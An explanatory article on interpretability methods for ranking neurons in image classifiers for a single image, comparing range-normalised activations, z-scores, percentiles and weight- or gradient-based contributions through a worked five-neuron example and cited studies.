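# Ranking neurons by their importance to a single image in vision networks

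## What it means for a neuron to matter to one image

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and computes a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "ski resort". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers that each turn the numbers they receive into new numbers for the next layer. The components that produce these numbers are called neurons, and a network may have thousands or millions of them. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often want to know which neurons mattered most when the network processed a particular image. Several methods rank neurons this way, but their rankings can disagree, partly because "important" can refer to several different quantities.

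### From pixels to class scores

A neuron multiplies each input by a number called its weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a layer with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One of its neurons has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its total is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, and its activation is also 0.666. Another has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its total is about −3.02 and its activation is 0. Training sets the weights once, using a large collection of images, whereas the activation changes with every new image.

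A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter, which is a block of 5 by 5 by 3 weights, starts in one corner of the image. The network multiplies each of the 75 numbers under the filter by the corresponding weight, then adds the products and a bias to get one number. It repeats this at every position where the filter fits, 28 across and 28 down, which produces a 28-by-28 grid of values called a feature map. High values mark places where the image matches the filter's pattern. A layer applies many filters, and each filter with its feature map forms one channel. The next layer's filters slide over the whole stack of feature maps, so later layers can respond to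 combinations of earlier patterns. According to Li and colleagues, first-layer filters often respond to oriented edges and opposing colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

Near the end, many networks average each remaining feature map down to a single number, then compute a weighted sum of those averages for each class. That sum is the class's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017) treats the logits as the evidence for each class. A last function, the softmax, turns all the logits together into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "dog" can therefore rise merely because the logit for "wolf" has fallen. If neurons were ranked by their effect on the probability of "dog", a neuron that only lowers the "wolf" logit would appear to support "dog".

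According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have since taken over. A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and sends all the tokens through a series of blocks. Each block has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention mixes information between tokens, in proportions that the network computes from the tokens themselves. The MLP processes each token separately. Each of its hidden elements uses its own weights to compute a weighted sum of the token's numbers, then applies a function similar to ReLU. Another set of weights turns the results back into a token. After the last block, the network computes the logits from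 one special token or from the average of all the tokens.

The hidden elements of the MLP are the closest counterpart to channels. Each one applies the same weights to every token and so yields one value per patch, much as a filter yields one value per position. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) use this parallel to apply a method for convolutional networks to a standard vision transformer, treating tokens as the spatial dimension and hidden dimensions as channels. The parallel is a working assumption. In their experiments, removing selected components was less effective on the transformer than on convolutional networks, and they leave open how best to combine the values from different tokens.

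### What counts as one neuron

Researchers use the word "neuron" inconsistently. Feucht and Bau explain that many authors apply it to a whole filter, whose output is a feature map, while others call the feature map a channel and reserve "neuron" for one position within it. *Feature Visualization* uses the narrower sense, as does *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), which then adds up the scores of all the neurons in a filter. A layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid has 512 neurons to rank in the broad sense and 100,352 in the narrow one.

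The broad sense suits a ranking better, because a list of single positions would mix up what a filter responds to with where in the image it responded. In this sense, a neuron, or unit, is a component of a layer that receives one score as a whole, either a channel in a convolutional network or a hidden element of an MLP in a transformer. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit more broadly, as any quantity that takes a single value for each input. This includes the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active elements. Each latent is a direction in those activations.

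Scoring a channel as a whole means reducing its feature map to one number. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) does this with a summary function such as the mean or the maximum. Any ranking of channels depends on this choice, even if the report doesn't mention it, because the mean and the maximum can order the same channels differently. For example, one channel might have the value 10 at four positions of a 14-by-14 grid, where a dog's face is, and zero elsewhere, while another has the value 1 everywhere. The face channel ranks higher by the maximum (10 against 1) but lower by the mean (about 0.2 against 1).

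### Three meanings of importance

When a network gives a high "dog" logit to a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a neuron can be important in three senses. First, its response to the photograph can be unusual. Judging this requires a reference set of other images on which to measure the neuron's typical and extreme activations. Range normalisation, for instance, expresses the activation for this photograph relative to the neuron's minimum and maximum over that set. Second, the neuron can contribute to the "dog" logit, and attribution methods estimate how much of the logit can be credited to it. Third, the logit might have been different without the neuron. Researchers test this by ablation, in which they replace the activation with another value, such as zero, and run the rest of the network again.

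A household's electricity bill for December shows how much the answers can differ. The Christmas lights run only in that month, so their consumption is very unusual, but they add pennies to the total. The fridge uses the same amount every month and accounts for a fair share of the bill. Two electric heaters in the living room account for most of the rest, and they share a thermostat. If the family removes one heater, the other runs for twice as long and the bill hardly changes. The thermostat draws almost no current, but without it both heaters would run all night. The appliance that mattered most to this bill could be the lights, a heater or the thermostat, depending on what "mattered" means.

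Neural networks show the same divergence, which Melander and colleagues explain with two terms from neuroscience. A neuron's receptive field is what it responds to in the input, and its projective field is the effect of its response on the output. Activation reflects only the receptive field, whereas contribution depends on both. A neuron can respond strongly to the dog photograph and still lower the "dog" logit, because later weights may be negative even though an activation after a ReLU never is. Melander and colleagues computed both quantities for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, over 50,000 images. In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so many channels that were active on an image had little estimated effect on its top class.

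Dhamdhere and colleagues compared filters' activations with the effect of removing them. On 100 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they removed one filter at a time and measured how far the logit of the predicted class fell. The correlation between a filter's activation and this fall was 0.07, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 none. At least in the network they studied, the size of a response is therefore a poor guide to how the leading filters rank by effect of removal. The correlation covers only the ten top-scoring filters per image, out of 5,484, and a correlation within such a narrow group can be much weaker than one across the whole network. It also uses raw activation, without adjusting for each filter's usual range.

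### One image, one class, a whole dataset

A neuron's importance also depends on how many images it is measured over. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer in turn and measured how much worse the network became at recognizing each class. The four units whose removal most hurt recognition of "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the results of removing larger sets.

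| Units removed from the layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" against all other scenes (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units have little effect on the network's performance across the whole dataset, but the network depends on them almost entirely to recognize the one class. The units were ranked on training images and the damage was measured on separate images, so the result does not come from fitting the ranking to the test images.

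An earlier ablation study had suggested that units which respond selectively to one class may even harm a network's performance, and that studying them individually could be misleading. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) separated overall accuracy from accuracy on specific classes and found instead that a unit's selectivity predicted its importance to particular classes reasonably well.

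A unit can be important for a class without being important for every image in it. The tree unit helps the network recognize ski resorts in general, but it has nothing to respond to in a photo of one taken above the treeline. Dhamdhere and colleagues found one filter that responds to glare and another that responds to red regions, both influential on several images with different labels. Such filters could decide how a single image is classified without standing out in the average for any class.

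Surveys of the field have no obvious place for rankings of this kind. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, divide explanations into local (about a single sample), semi-local (about a class or concept) and global (about the whole model). They list neuron-level explanation as global, but also count the hidden activations for one sample among the objects of local explanation. Ranking neurons for one image is both local and global, because the scores apply to that image but a reference set, or a description of what a neuron usually responds to, brings in other images. The activations of one image alone don't give a wider picture of the network, a weakness that *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares to inspecting a forest one tree at a time.

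### Neuron rankings and pixel heatmaps

The most familiar explanation of a single prediction is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions of the image that most influenced the output. Bau and colleagues describe the difference between a heatmap and a neuron ranking as one between where and what. A heatmap may highlight a dog's head without indicating whether the network relied on the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the collar. A neuron ranking can distinguish these possibilities if someone can establish what the top neurons respond to, but the ranking alone doesn't show where in the image they responded.

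Some methods link channels to regions of the image. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) traces evidence backwards from the output through the hidden channels to the image, producing a table that relates each channel to each region. In an experiment with 200 photographs of animals, half of the traced evidence passed through 24 of the 512 channels in a late layer, and through 65 channels in an earlier one. The ten leading channels for the head drew 76% of their evidence from the head. In every photograph, their share from the head exceeded the head's share of the ordinary pixel heatmap, so the channels carried more specific information than the heatmap did. These percentages depend on the method's rules for distributing evidence, and different rules could change them.

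### A five-neuron example

The invented five-neuron layer below represents the last hidden layer of a small classifier that has just processed the photograph of a dog on a lawn. The minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation (how widely the values spread around the mean) come from a reference set that is also invented. The weight connects each neuron to the "dog" logit.

| Neuron | Activation | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight |
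|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (almost always on) | 9.0 | 7.5 | 10 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| B (fur) | 4.0 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| C (grass) | 3.0 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| D (dog face) | 6.0 | 0 | 40 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| E (tiny responses) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Neuron D's maximum of 40 comes from one extreme image in the reference set. The "dog" logit is 8.61, the sum of weight times activation over the five neurons, with no bias. A plain sum is realistic for a last hidden layer. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* examines InceptionV1, a convolutional network in which the logits are linear in the final layer's activations. In earlier layers the relation is not linear, because later layers apply their own non-linear functions before the output, so the effect of one neuron depends on the other neurons' activations.

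## Ranking neurons by activation relative to their range

In the five-neuron example, neuron A has the highest activation for the photograph of the dog, at 9.0. It would also rank near the top for a photograph of a bridge or a teapot, because its activation never falls below 7.5 on the reference set. Neuron E's activation is only 0.2, but it never exceeds 0.25 on the reference set, so 0.2 is a strong response for E. Ranking neurons by activation relative to their range accounts for these differences by comparing each neuron's activation with its own responses to other images.

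The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer of the network.
2. Run the network on the image and reduce each neuron's output in that layer to one number, for example by averaging its feature map.
3. Run the network on a reference set, reduce the outputs in the same way, and record each neuron's lowest and highest number.
4. Subtract the neuron's minimum from its activation for the image, then divide by the difference between its maximum and its minimum.
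5. Sort the neurons by the result.

A neuron's score for an image is (*a* − min) / (max − min), where *a* is its activation for the image and min and max are its lowest and highest activations on the reference set. The score is 0 when *a* equals min and 1 when *a* equals max.

The choice of layer determines which features can appear in the ranking, since early layers respond to edges and colours and late ones to parts of objects. Researchers often use the last hidden layer. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), which compares neurons across trained networks, uses the 2,048 averaged channels just before ResNet-50's logits. For vision transformers, it uses the class token, from which the network computes its logits. Each element of this token has one value per image, so the same five steps apply even though the elements are not hidden elements of an MLP.

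### Reducing a feature map to one number

The mean and the maximum can order the same channels differently, as the earlier face channel example showed. Ranking by the mean favours features that cover much of the picture, such as grass, while ranking by the maximum favours small, distinct ones, such as an eye.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for labelling neurons with words, uses the mean but notes that any function returning a single number would do. The mean is preferable in the last convolutional layer of many networks because they average the feature maps there, so the rest of the network receives only the mean. In earlier layers, the next filters read individual positions, so no single number captures everything they receive.

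Normalisation removes some of the disagreement between the two summaries. Suppose a channel detects eyes, and its 7-by-7 feature map for the image is 9.8 in one cell and zero in the other 48, which gives a mean of 0.2. If eyes are small in every reference image, the channel's highest mean might be 0.25. Its score is then 0.8, so it ranks high despite its low mean. But a single reference image with an eye filling half the frame could raise the highest mean to 4.9, and the score would drop to 0.04.

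Activations have to be summarized the same way for the image and for the reference set. To build its maps, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* recorded activations at one random position in each of a million images, excluding the edges because of boundary effects. Limits measured this way show how high a neuron's activation gets at a single position, which can be far above its mean over any whole image. Dividing an image's mean activation by such a limit would give a score that is too low, especially for neurons that respond to small features.

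In a transformer, where tokens take the place of positions, the mean can dilute local responses even more. An activation of 9.8 at one of 196 patches, with zero at the rest, gives a mean of 0.05. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder latents in early layers often respond this locally, to just a few patches of an image and sometimes to one.

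The maximum keeps these responses, but in some vision transformers, a few tokens take on abnormally large values. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces these values to a small number of neurons that activate strongly at those tokens. A maximum over tokens would pick up these peaks even if they had little to do with what the picture shows. Reading each neuron only at the class token avoids both problems but ignores its activations at the patches.

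### Why raw activations are not comparable

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes activations as unitless numbers. In a ReLU network, the scale of each neuron's activation is arbitrary. A neuron with incoming weights *w* and bias *b* computes *a* = ReLU(*w·x* + *b*) from its inputs *x*, and each neuron in the next layer receives *v* × *a*, where *v* is the outgoing weight. If we multiply *w* and *b* by a positive number *c*, the activation becomes *ca*, because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* × ReLU(*z*). If we also divide every outgoing weight by *c*, the next layer still receives (*v*/*c*) × *ca* = *v* × *a*. The network therefore gives the same output for every image, even though this neuron's activation is *c* times as large.

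Rescaling neuron E with *c* = 50 raises its activation from 0.2 to 10 and lowers its weight from 0.3 to 0.006. It still adds 0.06 to the "dog" logit, but it moves from last to first in the ranking by raw activation. Its range-normalised score stays at 0.8 (0.2 / 0.25 before, 10 / 12.5 after), because the minimum and maximum grow by the same factor as the activation and *c* cancels out. The same holds for channels, since the mean and maximum of a feature map both scale with *c*.

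*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states that this argument holds only if multiplying the activation function's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. ReLU meets this condition. GELU, a smooth function common in vision transformers, meets it only approximately, and only for large inputs. The exact argument therefore doesn't apply to a GELU network, but this doesn't mean that the network's neurons share a common scale.

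In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) tested how rescaling neurons affects pruning, which shrinks a network by removing neurons. He argued that two ReLU networks computing the same function should lose the same neurons. One existing method keeps the neurons whose activations vary most over a dataset. Asiaee rescaled neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100, leaving the function unchanged, and compared the sets of neurons the method kept. Their overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, fell to 0.35, while random selection would give about 0.33. A score that multiplies each neuron's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights kept identical sets. These scores are for a whole dataset, but raw activations on one image depend on scale in the same way.

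Asiaee's rescaling is deliberately extreme, and the scales in an ordinary trained network may differ much less. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) provides some indirect evidence. Ma and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded which neuron in each layer had the highest raw activation for each photograph. Only 26.8% of the neurons ever came first in their layer, and only 42.3% ever came in the top three. Ma and colleagues suggest that these neurons might form the skeleton of the network's main functions. However, differences in scale would produce the same pattern, because a neuron with large typical activations would often lead its layer regardless of what the images showed.

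### Four ways to normalise

The min-max formula is one of several that put neurons on a common scale. A simpler one divides a neuron's activation by its maximum. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) use this relative activation in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* to visualize what a neuron responds to. They average up to 100 image crops that each bring the neuron to at least 70% of its maximum, weighting each crop by its relative activation.

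They were comparing images for one neuron, where every activation is divided by the same maximum, so the division cannot change the order of the images. A ranking compares neurons for one image, and because each neuron's activation is divided by that neuron's own maximum, the order depends heavily on those maxima.

The z-score is (*a* − mean) / standard deviation, so a z-score of 3 means that the activation is three standard deviations above the neuron's average. The percentile is the share of reference images on which the neuron's activation was lower. Rescaling does not affect any of the four measures, but they rank the five neurons differently. The table gives each neuron's score and, in brackets, its rank. It leaves out the percentile, which requires the full list of reference activations.

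| Neuron | Raw activation | Divided by maximum | Min-max range | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (almost always on) | 9.0 (1) | 0.90 (1) | 0.60 (3) | 0.5 (5) |
| B (fur) | 4.0 (3) | 0.50 (4) | 0.50 (4) | 3.5 (3) |
| C (grass) | 3.0 (4) | 0.75 (3) | 0.75 (2) | 3.0 (4) |
| D (dog face) | 6.0 (2) | 0.15 (5) | 0.15 (5) | 4.7 (2) |
| E (tiny responses) | 0.2 (5) | 0.80 (2) | 0.80 (1) | 9.5 (1) |

Dividing by the maximum leaves A in first place. Most of A's activation is a baseline, since A produces at least 7.5 for every reference image, and a constant bias in the next layer could supply that amount instead. Subtracting the minimum removes this baseline and lowers A's score from 0.90 to 0.60, so E and C lead. That score still exaggerates how unusual A's response is, since A's average activation of 8.8 would already score 0.52. The z-score corrects for this by measuring from the average, and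 it ranks A last.

The z-score is also biased, in favour of neurons that rarely respond. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on a fraction *p* of the reference images and 0 on the rest, its mean is *p* and its standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so its z-score when active is √((1 − *p*) / *p*). This is 1 for a neuron that responds to half of the images, 3 for one that responds to 10%, and about 32 for one that responds to 0.1%. The min-max score is 1 for each of these neurons when it is active.

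Differences of this size occur within a single layer. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) lists neurons that respond to anywhere from about 0.1% to 100% of its test images. Favouring neurons that rarely respond makes sense for finding what is unusual about the image, but it would mislead anyone who takes the z-score as a measure of how strongly a feature is present.

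Percentiles go further in this direction. For a neuron that is silent on 99.9% of the reference images, any activation above zero lands in the top 0.1%, however faint it is. An activation just above every reference value gets the same percentile as one ten times higher, so many neurons can tie for first place. Exact percentiles also take more memory because they need every value, which means about 102 million numbers for 2,048 channels and 50,000 images. The other measures need only a few running totals per neuron. In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues recorded only the limits because measuring each neuron's full distribution would take too much computation in a large network.

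Some neurons have no usable range. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) counts the images on which a neuron exceeds 80% of its own maximum, and it omits several neurons because no image activated them. An activation cannot be divided by a maximum of 0. Neurons such as E, whose range is tiny but not zero, cause more trouble because a trivial fluctuation can move them to the top of the ranking.

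One remedy is to add a small constant to the divisor. With a constant of 0.1, E's score falls from 0.80 to 0.57. But this makes the score depend on scale again, so multiplying E's activations by 50, as before, would raise its score to 0.79. Excluding neurons with tiny ranges has the same weakness, unless the cut-off also accounts for their outgoing weights.

### Negative activations

After a ReLU, the lowest possible activation is zero. GELU can go down to about −0.17, and the elements of a transformer's tokens can be far below zero. Dividing by the maximum doesn't make sense when activations can be negative. If a neuron's highest activation is −2, an activation of −4 scores 2, while the maximum scores 1.

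The min-max formula still works, but it gives the lowest score to the most negative activation, which may be as informative as the highest one. Similarly, many visual neurons in the brain are active even at rest, and certain features suppress them below that level. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) therefore describes visual neurons in monkeys by the images that activate each one least as well as those that activate it most. It uses a model that predicts the neurons' responses to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

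If elements of a network behave like the neurons in monkeys, a ranking should measure distance from the typical value in either direction, for example by using the absolute value of the z-score. Whether they do has to be checked in each layer, because the evidence from monkeys can't show how a network behaves.

*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2025) found that mid-range activations of output neurons reveal associations that the highest activations do not, including misleading ones that a network has learned from its training data. A list of the ten highest scores would leave out these mid-range activations.

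### Outliers and the size of the reference set

Neuron D, which detects dog faces, comes last in the min-max ranking for a photograph of a dog. Its score is low because its activation on one reference image was 40. A common remedy is to use a high percentile as the upper limit instead of the maximum. If the 99.9th percentile of D's activations is 7, its score rises from 0.15 to 0.86 and it moves to first place, provided that the other neurons have no outliers and their limits stay about the same.

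Engineers met this problem when converting ordinary networks into spiking ones, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The conversion requires an upper limit for the activations. *Theory and Tools for the Conversion of Analog to Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rueckauer, Lungu and colleagues, 2016) measured activations in the first convolutional layer of a network on 16,666 small photographs. The highest was 23.16, but the 99.9th percentile of the non-zero activations was 6.83. *Progressive Tandem Learning for Pattern Recognition with Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) found that the maximum activation in the first layer was five times the 99th percentile. Both papers therefore recommend using a percentile as the limit.

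These figures are for whole layers, but single neurons show the same pattern. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that one ResNet-50 neuron's activations range from 6.37 to 7.84 for the top 0.01% of images, from 2.88 to 4.59 for those between the top 0.1% and the top 1%, and from 1.13 to 2.88 for those between the top 1% and the top 10%. An image that activates this neuron more than 99% of others do can therefore score only 2.88 / 7.84 = 0.37. Neuron A in the example scores 0.52 on an average image, so a min-max ranking would place it above the ResNet-50 neuron, even though the ResNet-50 neuron's response is in its top 1%.

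A percentile limit has a drawback that Rueckauer and colleagues call saturation. Activations above the limit either score more than 1 or, if the researcher caps them at the limit, all tie at 1. The limit also needs enough images to be reliable. Only one image in a set of 1,000 lies above the 99.9th percentile, compared with 50 in a set of 50,000, so an estimate from the smaller set is hardly steadier than the maximum.

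A larger reference set tends to have a higher maximum, even without outlier images. Suppose a neuron's activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the share of images above any value *a* is e^(−*a*). The expected maximum over *n* images is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which grows by about 2.3 each time the set becomes ten times larger. The expected maximum is about 7.5 for 1,000 images and 14.4 for a million. With the minimum close to zero, an activation of 5 scores 0.67 against the smaller set and 0.35 against the larger. Its percentile is about 99.3 and its z-score about 4 for both sets.

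A larger reference set changes the ranking because neurons' activation distributions have different tails. If every neuron had this exponential distribution, a larger set would lower all the scores by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. But a second neuron might have activations spread evenly between 0 and 8. An activation of 4.8 on that neuron scores 0.60 against any large reference set, because the maximum is always close to 8. The exponential neuron's score falls from 0.67 with 1,000 reference images to 0.35 with a million, so it drops below the second neuron even though the image and the network are the same.

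Two reference sets of the same size can also give different scores. For the exponential neuron, the maximum over 1,000 images has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so an activation of 5 could easily score 0.57 with one random sample and 0.81 with another. A simple check is to split the reference set in half, rank the neurons using each half, and see whether the same neurons rank highest.

### Neuron ranges in software testing

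The most systematic use of per-neuron ranges comes from software testing. Programmers measure coverage, the share of a program that their tests run, and researchers have looked for a counterpart in neural networks. In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and divide the range between them into *k* equal sections. A set of test images covers a section if at least one image produces an activation inside it. The network's coverage is the fraction of all neurons' sections that the test images cover.

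The section an activation falls in is in effect its min-max score, rounded to the nearest step of 1/*k*. Ma and colleagues use it to judge a set of test images rather than to rank neurons, and they pick out the top neurons in a layer by raw activation. Their results still show how min-max scores are distributed in large networks. With 1,000 sections per neuron, their 5,000 ImageNet photographs covered 43.0% of the sections in ResNet-50 and 32.2% in VGG-19, another convolutional network. If activations were spread evenly over each range, 5,000 images would be expected to cover more than 99%. Real activations are concentrated in part of the range, which fits the long tails described above.

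*DeepGauge* also counts the neurons whose activations on test images fall outside their training range. In ResNet-50, 4.7% of neurons exceeded their training maximum on at least one of the 5,000 photographs, and 1.3% exceeded it by more than a standard deviation. A min-max score can therefore be greater than 1 for an image outside the reference set. Such scores are worth checking because they may indicate an unusual image. When Ma and colleagues added adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to make the network misclassify them, the share of neurons above their training maximum rose from 4.7% to as much as 13.1%.

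It is less clear whether such measures help to find errors. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) tried using coverage criteria to decide which images to test first and found them neither effective nor efficient. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and listed the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. An activation near or beyond the edge of a neuron's range is unusual, but this literature gives little reason to assume that it also affects the output.

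### How common range-normalised rankings are

Looking at activations is a standard way to search for important neurons. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) lists it alongside ablation and weight masking. However, ranking neurons for a single image by their activation relative to their min-max range appears to be rare in published research. Several tools from 2025 and 2026 come close but omit some of the steps.

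*LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to describe what neurons respond to, prints each neuron's 99th-percentile activation next to its responses. Readers can use this to judge whether a response is high for that neuron, but the method doesn't use it to rank neurons. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) displays sparse autoencoder latents as a vision-language model processes an input. It can scale each latent separately, but only over the displayed tokens, so the scaled values show where the latent is strongest, not whether its response is unusual. It also uses a dataset to remove latents that are active too often or too strongly, which is a simple control for components that are almost always on.

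*ChannelExplorer* (2025), an interactive tool for comparing a layer's channels across images, scales its feature maps by the lowest and highest values in the whole layer. This shared scale makes the maps easy to display but preserves the order of the raw activations, so in the five-neuron example A would still come first and E last.

Some of this work also treats a high activation as a sign of influence. *ChannelExplorer* describes comparing activation patterns between classes as a way to identify channels' contributions. *Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2024) makes the assumption explicit in a method for detecting adversarial images. The method divides each activation by the sum of all activations in its layer, then adds up the results from largest to smallest until they reach a chosen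 share of the total. The neurons included in that sum get an influence of 1, and the rest get 0.

Dividing by the layer's sum keeps the order of the raw activations, so the score still depends on each neuron's arbitrary scale. In the example, neuron A would have the largest share, 41%, although it adds only 0.45 to a logit of 8.61. The detector may still work well, since a pattern of activations can reveal a manipulated image even if the most active neurons didn't cause the prediction.

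In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) object to using activation as a measure of importance. They argue that coverage criteria such as those in *DeepGauge* do not account for how neurons affect the network's decision. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they compared the activations of a set of neurons with scores computed by tracing the output back through the weights, and found that the two were quite different.

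## Ranking neurons by their contribution to the output

In the five-neuron example, the "dog" logit is a plain sum, so each neuron contributes its weight times its activation. D contributes 0.7 × 6.0 = 4.2 and B contributes 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6. A adds 0.45, C 0.30 and E 0.06, for a total logit of 8.61. The resulting order, D, B, A, C, E, is the reverse of the order by min-max score. An exact reversal is unlikely in a real layer, but the two orders can easily differ because the min-max score doesn't include the weight and the contribution doesn't depend on the neuron's range.

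*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2018) uses this score to explain single predictions. Network Dissection is a method that labels each unit with the visual concept its responses match best. Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a network's last features. For a given image, they multiplied each unit's activation by the classifier's weight for the predicted class and sorted the products. They then displayed the top units' labels next to the parts of the image where those units responded. The quality of the resulting short list of named parts depends on the quality of the labels.

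Even in this exact case, the ranking depends on a baseline value. Multiplying the weight by the activation uses a baseline of zero to represent the neuron's absence, but neuron A's activation is never near zero. Using the neuron's mean activation over the reference set as the baseline instead gives a contribution of weight × (activation − mean). The table shows each score with its rank in brackets.

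| Neuron | Weight × activation | Weight × (activation − mean) | Min-max score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (almost always on) | 0.45 (3) | 0.01 (5) | 0.60 (3) |
| B (fur) | 3.60 (2) | 3.15 (2) | 0.50 (4) |
| C (grass) | 0.30 (4) | 0.24 (3) | 0.75 (2) |
| D (dog face) | 4.20 (1) | 3.92 (1) | 0.15 (5) |
| E (tiny responses) | 0.06 (5) | 0.06 (4) | 0.80 (1) |

Neuron A drops from third place to last because almost all of its 0.45 is present for every image. Scores measured from zero explain the logit itself, while those measured from the mean explain why this photograph's logit differs from a typical one, which is often what people want to know.

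The ranking also depends on the target output. Suppose that B has a weight of 0.85 for the "wolf" logit and D has a weight of 0.30. B then adds 3.6 to "dog" and 3.4 to "wolf", so it barely separates the two, while D widens the gap by (0.70 − 0.30) × 6.0 = 2.4. To explain why the network chose "dog" over "wolf", the difference between the logits is a better target than the "dog" logit alone. A more general remedy is to subtract each neuron's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to any one class, as Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) did in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*. This works because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

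### Gradients in deeper layers

A neuron in an earlier layer has no single weight connecting it to the logit, since its activation passes through other neurons first. The usual substitute is the gradient ∂F/∂y, the rate at which the target output F changes with the neuron's activation y when the rest of its layer stays the same. If the gradient is 0.7, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.007.

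Gradient times activation uses this rate as if it were a weight. For a channel, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on the image and record the layer's activations.
2. Choose a target logit and compute its gradient with respect to every activation in the layer, which takes one backward pass through the network.
3. Multiply the gradient by the activation at each position of the feature map.
4. Add up the products over all positions.

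A negative total means the channel lowered the logit, which cannot be determined from activation alone. In the last hidden layer, the gradient equals the weight, so the score equals weight times activation. The rescaling described earlier does not change the score, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows.

Gradient times activation is misleading where the output isn't linear in the activation. For example, in F = 1 − ReLU(1 − y), y inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits the output. F rises from 0 to 1 as y does, then stays flat because the second neuron is silent. At y = 2 the gradient is 0, so the score is 0, even though setting y to 0 would reduce F from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate it with the equivalent function min(y, 1), though their text misprints "min" as "max".

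The score can also overshoot the output. With F = ReLU(y − 1) and y = 1.1, the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the score is 1.1, eleven times the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the same problem but set y just below 1, where the gradient is 0 and the score does not overshoot, so their example needs y just above 1 instead.

Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, also produces a number for each channel. It averages the gradient over the feature map, so the weight of channel *k* is

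α*ₖ* = (1/*Z*) × the sum of ∂F/∂*A* over all *Z* positions,

where *A* is the channel's activation at a position. To draw the heatmap, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its α, adds up the maps and sets negative values to zero.

Ranking channels by α leaves out their activations. In the last convolutional layer of a network that averages its feature maps and then computes a weighted sum, the gradient at every position is the class weight divided by *Z*, so the ranking is the same for every image. In the example, it would be B, D, E, C, A for both the dog on the lawn and a teapot, and a channel with zero activation on the image could rank first.

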